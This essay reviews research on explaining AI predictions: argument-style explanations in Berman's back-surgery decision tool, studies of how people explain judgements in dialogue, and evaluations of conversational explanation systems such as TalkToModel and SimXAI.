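Feature attribution yields data of a kind. A system can report that a patient's back pain level is 4 and that this counted in her favour. But the attribution score doesn't show why the 4 counted, so the reader can't tell whether the model treated it as high or low. Some systems report even less. TalkToModel, a program that answers questions about a model's predictions, ranks features by importance without giving their values.

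Albini and colleagues tried to do better in 2021 with Deep Argumentative Explanations, a method that treats neurons or groups of neurons in a neural network as arguments that support or attack one another, depending on how they influence each other. As Berman describes it, the method could explain that a patient will probably be satisfied because her back pain is 3, despite a disability score of 45. The word "despite" shows that the disability score counted against this prediction, but as with feature attribution, the reader still can't tell whether 45 was too high or too low.

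Warrants are harder to obtain. Nguyen and colleagues word counterfactual explanations to imply a rule, as in "back pain is too high". The implied rule may hold for this patient but not for a very similar one, because small changes in the input can have large effects on a neural network. Another option is to train a simple model to imitate the opaque one and extract rules from it, but those rules are certain to hold only for the simple model. Kaczmarek-Majer and colleagues generate summaries such as "most patients with a high predicted chance of satisfaction have little back pain" and attach a degree of truth between 0 and 1, which at least shows the reader that the rule is approximate.

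Two other groups, Feustel and colleagues and Schindler and colleagues, supply the warrant from outside the model. If a user asks why the length of a loan matters, the system might answer that lenders prefer short loans because borrowers are more likely to be able to repay them. Most people would accept this, and it may be true of lenders, but it isn't evidence of how the model uses loan length. Berman suggests that the system could give both kinds of information and say where each comes from. It would explain that the model has only picked up a correlation, then separately offer the usual reason for it.

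Being able to follow a model's steps doesn't solve the problem by itself. Berman gives the example of a small decision tree that predicts patients will be satisfied with surgery if their disability score is below 43 and they are younger than 73. The data are easy to read off a patient's path through the tree, but each path needs its own warrant. The number of paths can double with every level, so a large tree has very many rules that each cover few patients. For patients with a disability score of 43 or more, Berman's tree also checks whether their back pain is below 8, but predicts dissatisfaction either way. A system that recited the path would cite their back pain even though it made no difference to the prediction.

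Bayesian networks, which link variables by arrows and probabilities, show what form an argument must take when facts interact. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) distinguishes three kinds of inference. The first goes from cause to effect, as when we infer from a turned switch that the light is on. The second goes from effect to cause, as when we infer fire from smoke. In the third, evidence for one possible cause weakens the case for another. A wet floor suggests rain, but much less so if the sprinkler has been on. A linear model without interactions can't represent this, because a wet floor would add the same amount to the case for rain whether or not the sprinkler had been on.

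Presenting facts that interact like this as separate reasons would mislead. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) defines when arguments are independent, which determines whether to present them together or apart, and its method lists the independent ones in order of strength. In a medical evaluation, users found these explanations significantly more useful for understanding the network's reasoning than those of an existing method. The evaluation measured users' opinions, and a test of whether they could predict the network's conclusions would be more convincing.

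### "The model associates"

A warrant can be about the model ("the model associates milder back pain with a higher probability of success") or about patients ("patients with milder back pain are more likely to be satisfied"). The version about patients is shorter and sounds more natural, but Berman recommends the one about the model, because a claim about patients can be false even when it accurately reflects the model's coefficient.

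This can happen when two features are correlated. Suppose pain tends to be one point more severe for each additional year it has lasted. A model subtracts 0.4 for each point of severity and adds 0.1 for each year of duration. Someone whose pain has lasted a year longer then typically has a total that is 0.3 lower (−0.4 + 0.1). So patients with longer-lasting pain are generally less likely to be satisfied, although the coefficient for duration is positive. Saying "Patients with longer-lasting pain are more likely to be satisfied" would be false, and it might give false hope to someone who had been in pain for years.

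"The model associates longer-lasting pain with a higher probability of success" is safer because it describes the coefficient correctly. But a reader could still think the model usually predicts a higher probability of success for patients with longer-lasting pain, when in this example it usually predicts a lower one. The designer can prevent this misreading by adding "among patients who are otherwise alike".

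### A tool for decisions about back surgery

Berman and his co-authors applied the method to Dialogue Support, a tool that Swedish spine clinics already use. A doctor and a patient look at it together during a consultation of about 20 minutes to decide whether the patient should have surgery. The tool covers four diagnoses, including disc herniation and spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. For each diagnosis, it predicts whether the patient will be satisfied a year after an operation, whether the pain will be gone or much better by then, and how many days the patient will spend in hospital. This requires twelve models, which the researchers trained on data from Swespine, the national registry of spine surgery. The existing tool describes its models in general but doesn't explain individual predictions.

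The prototype starts from the average past patient with the same diagnosis and shows how each fact raises or lowers the prediction. In one sample screen, a 71-year-old with spinal stenosis has a 70 per cent chance of a successful outcome, compared with 61 per cent for the average patient. Relatively short durations of leg and back pain and relatively low disability raise the prediction, while other illnesses, treatment at a university hospital and relatively severe back pain lower it. The screen shows at most three facts on each side until the doctor asks for more, and the warrants appear only when the doctor opens a further panel. For example, one warrant is that disability can change the predicted success of surgery for spinal stenosis by up to 33 percentage points, and another is that back pain can change it by up to 13.

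Type of clinic shows the limits of the guarantee. Its three values (public, private and university hospital) have no inherent order, so "treated at university hospital" doesn't suggest which of the other two would be better. The panel, however, shows a ranking, with private clinics first. Treatment at a private clinic was also the most common fact in favour, and the prototype would have listed it among the top three for 46 per cent of past patients across all diagnoses and outcomes. A patient may well conclude that she should go to a private clinic, even though private clinics might just take the easier cases, in which case changing clinic wouldn't improve her chances.

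The 2025 paper argues that warrants should convey only the statistical patterns in the model and leave cause open, since causal stories could give users false ideas of how the model reaches its decisions. This advice is right but incomplete, because a patient choosing a clinic will draw her own conclusion about cause. The explanation could include a sentence telling her that the model doesn't show whether the clinic itself makes the difference.

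A rule from one of the twelve models may not hold for another. "Has university education" and "no university education" are both among the ten most common facts in favour of a good outcome. A single model of this type can't produce both, so the direction of the effect must differ between models. A doctor who learned from one prediction that education helps could be wrong about the next prediction for the same patient.

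### Four surgeons

The researchers invited five orthopaedic surgeons, who had all used the existing tool, to try an early prototype that covered only disc herniation and left out length of stay. Three came to a workshop, and a fourth tried the prototype alone and sent comments by email. One of the four was a co-author who had not worked on the prototype.

Each surgeon at the workshop saw a randomly generated patient and imagined the patient asking why the computer gave that particular probability of being satisfied. The surgeons wrote down short answers, and one chose to read his aloud. He told the patient that the probability was 76 per cent, which was 10 per cent worse than for an average patient. He explained that the patient had had back pain for a long time and had other diseases, and that the patient's age made a good result somewhat less likely. He added that being a pensioner also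 seemed to lower the probability.

The surgeon's answer agreed with what the tool showed, and therefore with the model, and he put the screen's contents into ordinary speech without help. But he wasn't entirely specific, since he didn't say whether the patient's age counted as high or low. He also explained the difference from the average patient, although the question was about the probability itself. Berman notes that the screen's design may have led him to do this.

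Two surgeons were unsure how to explain that the predictions came from historical data. One asked whether he could tell patients that the model relied on people who had given similar answers to theirs. The model learns its coefficients from every patient with the diagnosis and doesn't look up similar cases, as his wording implied, so the researchers added a note to make this clear. In Toulmin's terms, the surgeons understood the data and warrants well enough but lacked the backing.

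The surgeons also wanted the warrants to use positive wording, such as "the younger the age, the higher" instead of "the older the age, the lower", and to put the most important features first. They disliked the phrase "is estimated" and suggested "is calculated" or "results have previously shown". The researchers adopted "is calculated", which was the better choice because "results have previously shown" would have turned a statement about the model into one about patients, which can be false when features are correlated.

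One participant, a surgeon, asked whether the relation between age and satisfaction was really a curve rather than a straight line. Berman counts this as a success because the surgeon had understood the model well enough to disagree with it. But he could have read the rule about age in the panel of warrants, so his question doesn't show that he inferred it from a phrase like "relatively old age". The method depends on listeners supplying the rule themselves, and the workshop didn't directly test whether they do.

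Nobody objected to the wording of the data, and the comments were mostly favourable. But one answer read aloud is very little evidence of understanding, and all the participants were experts who knew the tool. No patients took part, although the tool is for them too. The researchers could have measured simulatability by asking the surgeons how the prediction would change if the patient had less pain. Berman describes the evaluation as preliminary and has a follow-up study under way.

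### The cost of simple models

The surgeon who asked about age was right. When Berman fitted a curve to the data, satisfaction peaked at an age of around 35. The decline below that age was very small, so a straight line loses little accuracy here. In other cases, such as a medicine that is useless at low doses and toxic at high ones, a model that assumes the effect always runs in the same direction would be badly wrong, and even a faithful explanation of it would describe bad predictions.

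The twelve models aren't especially accurate. Given one patient who turned out to be satisfied and one who didn't, they assign the higher probability to the satisfied patient between 65 and 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Their simplicity may make them less accurate, or a questionnaire may not contain enough information to predict satisfaction much better. The thesis doesn't compare the models with a neural network or a random forest trained on the same patients, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

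Indirect evidence suggests that forcing a feature's effect to run in a steady direction reduces performance only slightly. For features with only a few ordered levels, such as how far a patient can walk, the researchers could either use a single number, which forces a steady direction, or treat each level as a separate category, which doesn't. They chose the number wherever it kept performance within a set tolerance of the best result, which it did in 32 of 33 cases across the twelve models. This evidence doesn't cover interactions between features, which all twelve models exclude.

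The method also limits precision because it describes a value only as relatively high or low, whereas people use words like "slightly" and "very". Adding such words would be easy but could mislead. Suppose a patient's disability is a little above average and her pain is in the top tenth, but disability contributes more because it has a much larger coefficient. If the system called her disability "somewhat high" and her pain "very severe", she would assume that pain mattered more.

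Berman proposes extending the method to generalised additive models, which also add up separate contributions but let each one follow a curve. With such a model, a listener can no longer safely infer "the younger, the better" from "relatively young". If satisfaction peaks at 35, that rule is false for a patient of 20. But since the designer can see the curve, the system can state the actual rule instead of leaving the listener to infer it: "The model gives the best chances to patients of about 35, and you are 62."

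## How people explain judgements to each other in dialogue

When the surgeon in Berman's workshop read out his explanation of the 76 per cent, no patient was there to respond. A patient might have asked how long "a long time" was, objected that she wasn't a pensioner, or just nodded for him to go on. Several researchers have studied what people do in such conversations, mostly hoping to build systems that can do the same.

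### Common ground

Common ground is what speakers mutually take to be understood, so knowing the same things isn't enough. If a clerk and an applicant both know that a loan requires 50 points, but the clerk doesn't know that the applicant knows, he will tell her unnecessarily. In Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 account of grounding, a remark becomes part of the common ground once both people believe that the listener has understood it well enough for their current purpose. The listener can show this by nodding, saying "uh-huh" or replying in a way that makes sense only if they have understood. People want more evidence when more depends on being understood, so listeners repeat back a phone number but not a remark about the weather.

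*Explanation as a Social Practice* (Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Clark and Meredyth Krych in which one person told another how to build Lego models. Pairs who could not monitor each other at all made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. A misunderstanding soon shows in a Lego model, but an applicant who misunderstands why the bank refused her may give no sign of it.

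### Building an explanation together

Rohlfing and colleagues argue that the explainer and the listener construct an explanation together, and that this includes working out which question it should answer. An applicant may first ask why the bank refused her, learn that years in the job count, and then ask whether her previous job counts too. Rohlfing and colleagues call the explanandum, the thing to be explained, a "moving target". In their view, research on explainable AI wrongly treats the listener as passive and assumes that the gap in her knowledge can be identified beforehand. Adapting an explanation to her profession or expertise doesn't solve this, because her understanding changes during the conversation.

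The explainer therefore has to monitor and scaffold throughout. Monitoring means watching for signs of what the listener has understood. Scaffolding means giving temporary help that takes her slightly beyond what she could manage alone. The term "scaffolding" comes from research on adults teaching children. For example, parents demonstrating an action made larger movements when a child's attention wandered.

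In their notation, C_EE[t] is the listener's understanding at time t. The explainer can't observe it, so he works with M_ER(C_EE[t]), his own estimate of it. G_ER[t] is what he wants her to understand at that point. He compares the two,

Δ(G_ER[t], M_ER(C_EE[t])),

and chooses his next remark to reduce the difference. Rohlfing and colleagues leave open how to calculate this difference and which signals should change the estimate, so the notation is closer to a list of research questions than to a procedure.

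This measure also leaves out how the decision was really made. It compares what the explainer wanted the listener to understand with what he believes she has understood, and the difference is zero when he believes the two match. Suppose a bank decides on applications by adding up digits, but a clerk there sincerely thinks it prefers high earners. If he convinces an applicant of this, checking at each step that she follows, the explanation succeeds by this measure even though their shared understanding is false.

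The view that explaining is a joint activity predates this framework. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, notes that some early explanation and tutoring systems assumed that only the human had to learn or change, whereas studies of people found that both sides adapt. *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand* (2022), which presents a collection of explanation dialogues for computational study, attributes to Rohlfing's group the stronger claim that explanations generally succeed only if both sides construct them. This seems too strong, because the sample letter from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency gave its reader everything she needed to dispute the decision, although she had no part in writing it.

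*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (2025) applies the framework to language models that act as explainers, and treats asking questions that reveal gaps in the listener's knowledge as part of monitoring. *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) criticises AI explanations because systems still present them to users instead of working them out with users.

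### A protocol from 398 dialogues

Rohlfing and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about how people adjust explanations to each other, since most of the evidence comes from other tasks. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) had studied explanation dialogues more directly in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They collected 398 dialogues of six types from journalists' interviews, supreme court transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots. They labelled each part of a dialogue as, for instance, a why-question, an explanation or a counterargument, and then worked out which kinds could follow which.

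In the resulting protocol, a dialogue opens with a question, an explanation or an argument. The explainer answers a question or asks what the questioner means. The listener can then accept the answer, ask a follow-up question that leads to further explanation, or dispute the answer. A dispute starts an argument inside the explanation, and once one side has given way or replied, the two can go back to explaining. Arguments occurred regularly in conversations between people, except in the Reddit sessions, but rarely when one party was a chatbot.

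An earlier model by the philosopher Douglas Walton includes a stage in which the explainer checks whether the listener has understood. Madumal and colleagues didn't find a separate checking stage in their data, so their protocol accepts the listener's word that they have understood. People may well talk this way, but the lenders in Chromik and colleagues' experiment thought they had understood the model until they took a test. Walton's idealised version may be the better guide for a system that explains loan decisions.

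The 398 dialogues come from only 20 transcripts, and 145 of the dialogues come from five court transcripts. Madumal and colleagues therefore checked the protocol on new conversations. Fourteen people played Ticket to Ride, a computer game about building railway lines, with help from a program that predicted an opponent's routes from his moves and eye movements. They could discuss the predictions with the program in a chat window, but they didn't know that a person in an observation room wrote its replies. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study. One player disputed a prediction and insisted that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The wizard agreed, because the opponent was now looking at El Paso.

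Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. The other five broke it because moves overlapped, as when a player started an argument before the previous exchange had finished. The high rate is less impressive because the wizard was also following the protocol and had instructions to end any dialogue in which the player left it. The result shows that people can talk to a system under these rules and rarely break them. Nobody measured whether the players understood the predictions any better.

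### Reasons that come unasked

The protocol specifies which move can come next, but not what a good reason contains. Berman examined the content of reasons more closely in a much smaller set of conversations about medical judgements. He searched the transcripts of 220 Norwegian consultations for the word "why" and read the results for explanations. He added dialogues from a Swedish textbook on talking to patients and from recordings of American anaesthetists during neurosurgery. The final set had 12 dialogues with 130 utterances in total. Four dialogues came from the consultations, two from the textbook and six from the operating theatre.

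In most cases the speaker gave reasons before anyone asked. One doctor suggested a new antidepressant and immediately added that the patient had taken the old one for over two months, at an increased dose, without any effect. An anaesthetist said that a patient probably needed fluid and that his urine looked dark, leaving a colleague to infer that the dark urine was the reason. Searching for "why" should have favoured consultations in which patients asked for reasons, so such requests may be even rarer in the rest of the archive. Four excerpts are too few to be sure.

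Giving reasons before being asked is a good habit for an AI system to copy. The model's reasons are available as soon as its prediction is, and some people will never ask for them. Sam, for example, thinks the bank approved him because he earns enough, so he sees nothing to ask about.

A reason can prompt further questions. In one Norwegian consultation, a doctor said he would like to X-ray the patient's lungs. When she asked why, he said her blood oxygen was a bit lower than one would expect. She asked how high it was, and he said it was 93 per cent, when it should be at least 95. She then asked whether this could be a sign of poor lung function. He replied that it was "terribly unspecific" and that he only wanted to see that there was nothing obvious in the lungs.

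Berman reconstructs the doctor's reasoning in three steps: the patient's oxygen was low, so something might be wrong with her lungs, so an X-ray was appropriate. The doctor left out the middle step, perhaps to avoid frightening her or because he preferred to cite something he had measured, and she supplied it herself by asking.

In a textbook dialogue, a patient asks what a finding implies rather than why the doctor believes it. The doctor reports that a sample from the airways showed cellular changes. The patient asks what that means and learns that it is a tumour, then asks whether that means cancer, and the doctor confirms that it does. A system that can only answer "why?" could not have helped this patient.

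The transcripts can't show whether the doctors gave their real reasons. Berman assumes that anything a doctor left unsaid had little influence on the judgement. But later in the X-ray conversation, the doctor said he routinely took chest X-rays of almost everyone. If that was true, he might have ordered one whatever the patient's oxygen level was. But he might have said this only to calm her, which is how Berman interprets it.

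### Two strangers and a personality test

Berman ran an experiment, which he later published with Christine Howes, to study explanations whose truth he could check. Participants listened to ten half-minute pieces of music and rated each on a four-point scale from "dislike very much" to "like very much". An AI used the ratings to estimate five personality traits, including openness, extraversion and neuroticism. It had one logistic regression model for each trait, with two to five musical preferences as inputs. Berman had trained the models on data from 1,000 users of the music website Last.fm.

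The participants then met in pairs in an online chat. In each pair, the operator saw the respondent's results, along with charts of how each preference had contributed to them. The respondent saw only the chat window and had to find out from the operator what the results were and what they were based on. Because the models were linear, the charts were accurate, so Berman could compare what an operator said with the actual basis of the estimate.

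Between 2022 and 2024, 74 people produced 35 dialogues with 779 utterances. Only nine dealt with the basis of the estimates. In the rest, people discussed what words like "openness" meant, whether they agreed with the results or what they were supposed to do next. Perhaps they would have been more curious about the basis of a decision with consequences. The participants were also an unusual group, since all 21 who reported their education had a university degree.

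### Rewriting a person's part for a machine

Berman analysed both sets of conversations by dialogue distillation, a method other researchers developed around 2000. The analyst rewrites a conversation between two people as it would have gone if a computer had taken the part of one of them, here the explainer. Each change the analyst has to make shows something the computer can't or shouldn't do.

Berman built a program to carry on these conversations while he was rewriting them. At first it could give only one reason at a time, and only on request, so the doctor's remark about antidepressants became three turns. The system suggested a change, the user asked why, and the system said that the patient had taken the current drug for a relatively long time. Berman later extended the program to give all three reasons along with the suggestion, as the doctor had.

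He rewrote the dialogues himself, with comments from his supervisor, and another analyst might have made different choices. He also adjusted both the program and the dialogues until they matched. In automated tests the program reproduces the rewritten dialogues, which shows that its rules work together, but not that it could handle a new conversation.

### False assumptions

After hearing their results, one respondent asked the operator why they were neurotic. The operator answered "no, minus 1,2", and the respondent worked out that they weren't. The respondent had wrongly assumed they were neurotic, and the operator would have confirmed the mistake by listing reasons.

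AI systems should also correct users in this way. A system always has access to its own prediction, and correcting the user prevents a false belief about the prediction she is asking about. Such corrections seem to be rare in practice, since Berman reports that none of the ten systems in a 2025 review could make them.

Correcting people about themselves is riskier. A respondent who listened to a lot of heavy metal asked whether loud, fast music was related to their score. The operator replied that the respondent seemed to prefer slower and quieter music, which the respondent called "the complete opposite". The AI's only information about the respondent was ten ratings. A system in this position should tell the user that its estimate of their taste comes from those ratings, so that the user can see which of them is better informed.

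### Questions without an answer

A respondent asked whether any particular answers had led to the results, such as a slight dislike of death metal. The operator explained that the screen didn't show the individual ratings, only what they added up to. The respondent said that this made things a lot clearer. Although the operator couldn't answer the question, admitting this gave the respondent a better idea of how the system worked. In the same chat, the respondent asked which answers had counted most towards a low score for agreeableness, and the operator replied with a definition of agreeableness, which sounded like an answer but didn't explain the score.

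Berman's rewritten system says in such cases that it has no information. This is honest, but it copies a limitation that belonged to the operators. They couldn't see what one rating had done, but the program could have calculated it. It measures a person's preference for, say, energetic music as an average over the tracks, weighted by the ratings:

(r₁a₁ + r₂a₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

The estimate of a person's preferred energy level is the average energy of the tracks, weighted by the person's ratings. Suppose someone rates two tracks on a scale from 1 to 4, giving 2 to a death metal song with an energy of 90 and 4 to a ballad with an energy of 30. Their estimated preference is (180 + 120) / 6 = 50. If they had given the death metal song 1, it would have been (90 + 120) / 5 = 42. Berman notes that a system could in principle rerun the estimate in this way and report the effect of the rating.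 A designer who considers only the explanations people managed to give will overlook explanations that a machine could give better.

Other questions cannot be answered from the model. One respondent wondered whether music influences personality or only the other way round. The models had learned which preferences go with which traits, but not whether either causes the other.

### Doubts about the source

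Operators often distanced themselves from the results with phrases such as "apparently" and "if I'm reading this correctly". When one respondent asked why the operator thought they were disagreeable, the operator answered "I don't know, but the results says…" and described the preferences associated with agreeableness. In another chat, a respondent learned that the AI had used data from only 1,000 people, all from Last.fm, and thought the group was small and rather special.

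Berman's system also hedges, using "I think you rate low on openness" when the model is moderately confident. The operators used "apparently" to express doubt about the AI or about their own reading of the charts, whereas the system uses "I think" to indicate that the model's probability isn't very high. That probability doesn't account for whether Last.fm users resemble the respondent. A model trained on data from the wrong people can still be highly confident, so the system has to state separately where its data came from.

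### What "I see" means

Speakers often gave several reasons in one turn, but sometimes they spread an explanation over several turns and continued when the listener responded. A doctor explaining why a patient couldn't have a lung transplant said that transplants were for other kinds of disease. The patient said "oh yes", and the doctor added that they were also for earlier stages. An operator who explained a respondent's conscientiousness score got the reply "mmm ic" (I see) and moved on to extraversion. These short replies let the listener set the pace, so a system that used them could give every reason without overwhelming the listener.

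People also sometimes say "I see" to end a subject politely. Rohlfing and colleagues point out that listeners come under pressure to show that they have understood, and suggest that the pressure may be weaker with a machine. They cite a study in which students asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher. If this holds more widely, people might say "I see" more sincerely to a machine than to a doctor, though they could still be wrong about how much they have understood.

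### Death metal

Most of what the operators said about the estimates was accurate. But one operator told a respondent that their neuroticism score was −1.7 and asked, "Do you not enjoy death metal". The respondent said they enjoyed it slightly, but not particularly. The operator replied "Fair enough" and added that this explained the slightly negative score.

The model had no input for death metal. The respondent's rating of a death metal track would have affected the estimate through qualities such as the track's energy, but the operator couldn't see by how much or in which direction. The operator apparently guessed that neurotic people like death metal and gave this as the reason for the score. The respondent saw only the chat, so could not have known that the reason was a guess.

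The same operator also told the respondent that imagination and creativity were reasons for a high openness score. Those terms came from the tool's definition of openness, and the AI hadn't assessed either quality. In another chat, a respondent was surprised to score low on neuroticism after quickly rejecting a track with growling vocals. The operator said that a neurotic person might or might not dislike the growling, and that they could "see reasons in both directions". This wording at least made it clear that the operator was speculating.

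One of the operators made up reasons, even though they all had accurate charts in front of them and no motive to deceive anyone. The operators were explaining a machine's judgement. Doctors explaining their own judgements have no chart of their reasoning to consult. They may make up reasons more often, and this wouldn't be clear from the transcripts.

### What the program can model

Berman's program, BKOS, keeps a record of the conversation and of what it treats as true about the case and the model. The record includes the questions still under discussion, the answers already given and rules. In an example about back surgery, one rule is "mild back pain supports a high probability of satisfaction".

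1. The user asks why the patient will probably be satisfied, and the program records this as an open question.
2. The program looks for a fact that is true of the patient and that supports the claim. It finds her relatively mild back pain, says so and records that it has given this answer.
3. The user says "I see". The question is still open, so the program searches again, skips the answer it has given and says, "Also, the patient has relatively low disability."
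4. When it has no more reasons, it stays silent.

The same search produces several of the other moves. If the user asks what mild back pain implies, the program looks for a claim that mild back pain supports. If one conclusion depends on another, the program can follow the chain back to the first fact or stop partway. If a question presupposes something that contradicts the record, the program rejects the presupposition. If the search finds nothing, the program replies that it has no information. If the user mentions death metal to the version that discusses personality, it replies that it doesn't understand what the term means in this context.

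The silence in the last step could mislead the user. When the program has called a probability "high", it answers "why?" only with facts in favour. A user who hears all of these and nothing else may reasonably infer that there are no reasons against the operation. In Berman's example, the patient has also had pain for a long time, which lowers the prediction. The program will confirm this if the user asks about it. If it has instead given the probability as 75 per cent, it will present both sides without further prompting. A designer should probably make it present both sides in every case.

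The program relies on another component to turn the user's sentences into formal questions, work out what "that" refers to and spot any presuppositions, which is a large part of the difficulty. The designer also has to supply a policy for whether the program gives facts or general rules, and how many at a time, because the transcripts don't show how people decide this.

Berman also left out several things that the human explainers did. The lung doctor's first reason was that transplants are rarely possible for anyone. The program can't give this reason, because it explains only what distinguishes one patient from a reference patient. It also can't represent who holds a belief, so it can't discuss its sources as the operators did. Berman split a disagreement between two anaesthetists about whether to insert a breathing tube through the mouth or the nose into two separate conversations, with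 the system recommending one route in each.

The program also checks a group of reasons one by one, and accepts the group if each reason supports the conclusion. This works for a linear model without interactions, but not for the reasoning of the doctor who wanted to change the antidepressant, because two months at a higher dose are a reason to switch only if the drug hasn't worked.

### From "people do this" to "systems should"

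Madumal and colleagues suggest that explanations modelled on human ones will be more intuitive, and therefore more likely to be "understood and accepted". But understanding and acceptance are different outcomes, and the respondent who heard about death metal may have accepted the explanation without learning anything true about the score.

Berman assumes from the start that an explanation has to reflect how the model works, and he leaves the death metal explanation out of the rewritten dialogues. This seems right, but he brought that norm to the transcripts rather than finding it in them, and much of his choice of which human habits a system should have depends on it. A designer who relied on observation alone would have to copy the invented reasons along with the honest admissions.

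A system could also offer guesses, which might keep a conversation going, if it labelled them as guesses. The operator who saw reasons in both directions did roughly this and misled nobody. This is harder for a system because its guesses and its reports of the model's reasons would come in the same voice, so the user would have to notice the label every time. The label would need to be at least as clear as that operator's wording.

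The norm also has drawbacks. When Berman rewrote the X-ray conversation, he replaced the doctor's evasive reply with a plain statement that low oxygen goes with a high risk of lung abnormality. This answer is clearer, but it may upset the patient more. Berman treated tact as outside the scope of his study, so anyone who builds a system for patients will have to decide how much of it to restore.

The listeners' questions in these dialogues are better evidence than the explainers' answers. A patient's question shows what she wanted to know, whether or not the doctor's answer was true. One example is also enough to show that people ask a certain kind of question, though nine or 12 dialogues are too few to show how often they ask it. A designer can therefore take the questions from the transcripts and the answers from the model. The main uncertainty is whether people would ask a machine the same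 things. The patients were talking to doctors and the respondents to strangers, and in the conversations that Madumal and colleagues collected, people argued readily with each other but hardly at all with chatbots.

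## Whether conversation with a system improves understanding

Several research groups have built programs that let people ask a machine such questions. These conversational explanation systems sit between the user and a predictive model. They interpret each question, choose a method that can answer it, run that method on the model and put the result into words.

Suppose the refused loan applicant, who has three years in her job, types "What if I'd been there for ten years?" The system has to work out that "there" means her current job and that she is asking about a changed input. The right method is to rerun the formula with ten years instead of three, which gives 50 + 20 − 20 = 50 points. The system then tells her she would have got the full loan. If she had asked why the bank refused her, the system would have needed a different method, such as feature attribution. An error at any step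 can make the answer false, and she sees only the final sentence.

### From rule traces to language models

MYCIN, the 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, hardly needed the first two steps. When it prompted a doctor for information about a patient, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply, or HOW to see which rules had led to a conclusion. The program used fixed patterns to translate the stored rule into English. Because it printed the same rule it used, there was little room for a false account of its reasoning. But doctors had to ask in a form the program recognised, and it had no record of why its rules made medical sense.

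TalkToModel, which Dylan Slack and colleagues published in 2023, accepts questions in ordinary English about models, including opaque ones. A language model, trained on example questions for the dataset at hand, translates each question into a command in a small formal language. The program carries out the command and fills in a template with the result. Because the template adds no claims of its own, falsehoods come from the earlier steps. The explanation method may misdescribe the model, as LIME's estimates sometimes do, or the language model may mistranslate the question.

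Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIMXAI*, give an example of a program misreading a question. A user asks TalkToModel what a diabetes model would predict if a patient's glucose level was 50, and learns that the patient would probably not have diabetes. The user then asks, "What if it was 105?" The program leaves glucose at 50, sets the patient's body mass index to 105 and reports that the model predicts diabetes. The model may well predict that for those values, but the user was asking about a glucose level of 105.

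Their own system, SimXAI, replaces both the interpreter and the templates with a single ready-made language model. The language model receives descriptions of 11 functions, including ones that fetch a prediction, explain it, find a change that would alter it, or describe the training data. It handles each message as follows.

1. The language model decides whether it needs a function at all. If not, it answers from what it learned in its own training.
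2. If it does, it picks a function and takes the inputs from the message or from earlier in the conversation. If something is missing, it asks the user.
3. The function runs on the predictive model and returns a result.
4. The language model puts the result into words.

In the diabetes conversation, SimXAI correctly took "it" to mean glucose. Designers also no longer have to write templates or train an interpreter for each new dataset. But the language model can now introduce a falsehood at every step except the third. The first step is perhaps the riskiest, because an answer from general knowledge may describe diabetes rather than the model that predicts it, and the user can't easily tell the difference.

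When Nguyen and colleagues tested SimXAI, it chose the right function for 86 per cent of isolated questions and for 92.5 and 96 per cent of questions in two sets of longer artificial conversations. These figures measure only the choice of function, so a mistake like TalkToModel's, which changed the wrong input, would not lower them. In a further test, 93.6 per cent of answers about one model and 91.5 per cent about another were fully supported by what the function had returned. Nguyen and colleagues stress that this measures faithfulness to the function's output and not to the predictive model. SimXAI can report LIME's output accurately even when that output is wrong about the model. A cautious designer could use a language model to interpret questions and keep templates for the answers.

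### What practitioners asked for

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed doctors, other healthcare professionals and policymakers in 2022 about the explanations they wanted. The interviewees strongly preferred dialogue in ordinary language to one-off explanations such as lists of important features. They wanted to treat a model as "another colleague" and hold it to account by asking why it had made a decision.

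This is good evidence that experts have follow-up questions that a fixed explanation doesn't answer. It doesn't show that asking those questions would help them understand a model better, since interviewees can report only what they would like to have.

### Three outcomes that can come apart

Felt understanding is how well users say they understand a system, and researchers measure it with questionnaires. Tested understanding is how well they answer questions about the system without help, for example by predicting its output in simulatability tests. Appropriate reliance means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

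A loan officer who knows exactly how a model scores applicants may still approve whatever it recommends, while another who has no idea how it works may catch its mistakes because she knows a lot about borrowers. People can also trust a system without understanding it. In the 2019 study by Malin Eiband and colleagues, explanations with no information about how a system worked led to about as much trust as real ones. A chatbot that gave only polite, empty replies might therefore score well on a trust questionnaire.

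People can also feel that they understand a system better than tests show they do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions with and without seeing its explanations of its earlier answers. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61 to 63 per cent.

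### Getting answers more easily

Nguyen and colleagues asked 30 people recruited online to use both the original TalkToModel and a version that replaced its interpreter and templates with SimXAI's language model. With each, participants answered multiple-choice questions about the diabetes data and the model, such as which feature mattered most for a certain patient. They got 92 per cent right with SimXAI and 59 per cent with the original, excluding questions they marked as unanswerable. They also needed about half as many turns per correct answer with SimXAI, and 80 per cent preferred it.

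Nguyen and colleagues present this as better understanding, but participants could consult the chatbot while they answered, so they could have copied the name of the most important feature without learning anything about the model. Both versions were also conversational, so the comparison shows that a chatbot works better if it interprets questions correctly, but not whether it works better than a chart.

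*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) studied explanations of why a plan can't achieve everything its user wants. In its simplest example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match are both in the evening. If the current plan includes the match and the parent asks how to find time to cook, a language model translates this into a formal question. A planning program then calculates which goals must be dropped, and a language model replies that the parent would need to cancel the match.

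In the experiment, 131 people had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon from 19 possible goals worth different numbers of points. The chat system was used by 66 people, while the other 65 picked from a fixed set of questions and got answers from templates. The chat group rated their interface as significantly more helpful for improving their plans and for making the task easier. Their plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 points out of a possible 27, compared with 20.5 in the other group. Both groups took about the same time.

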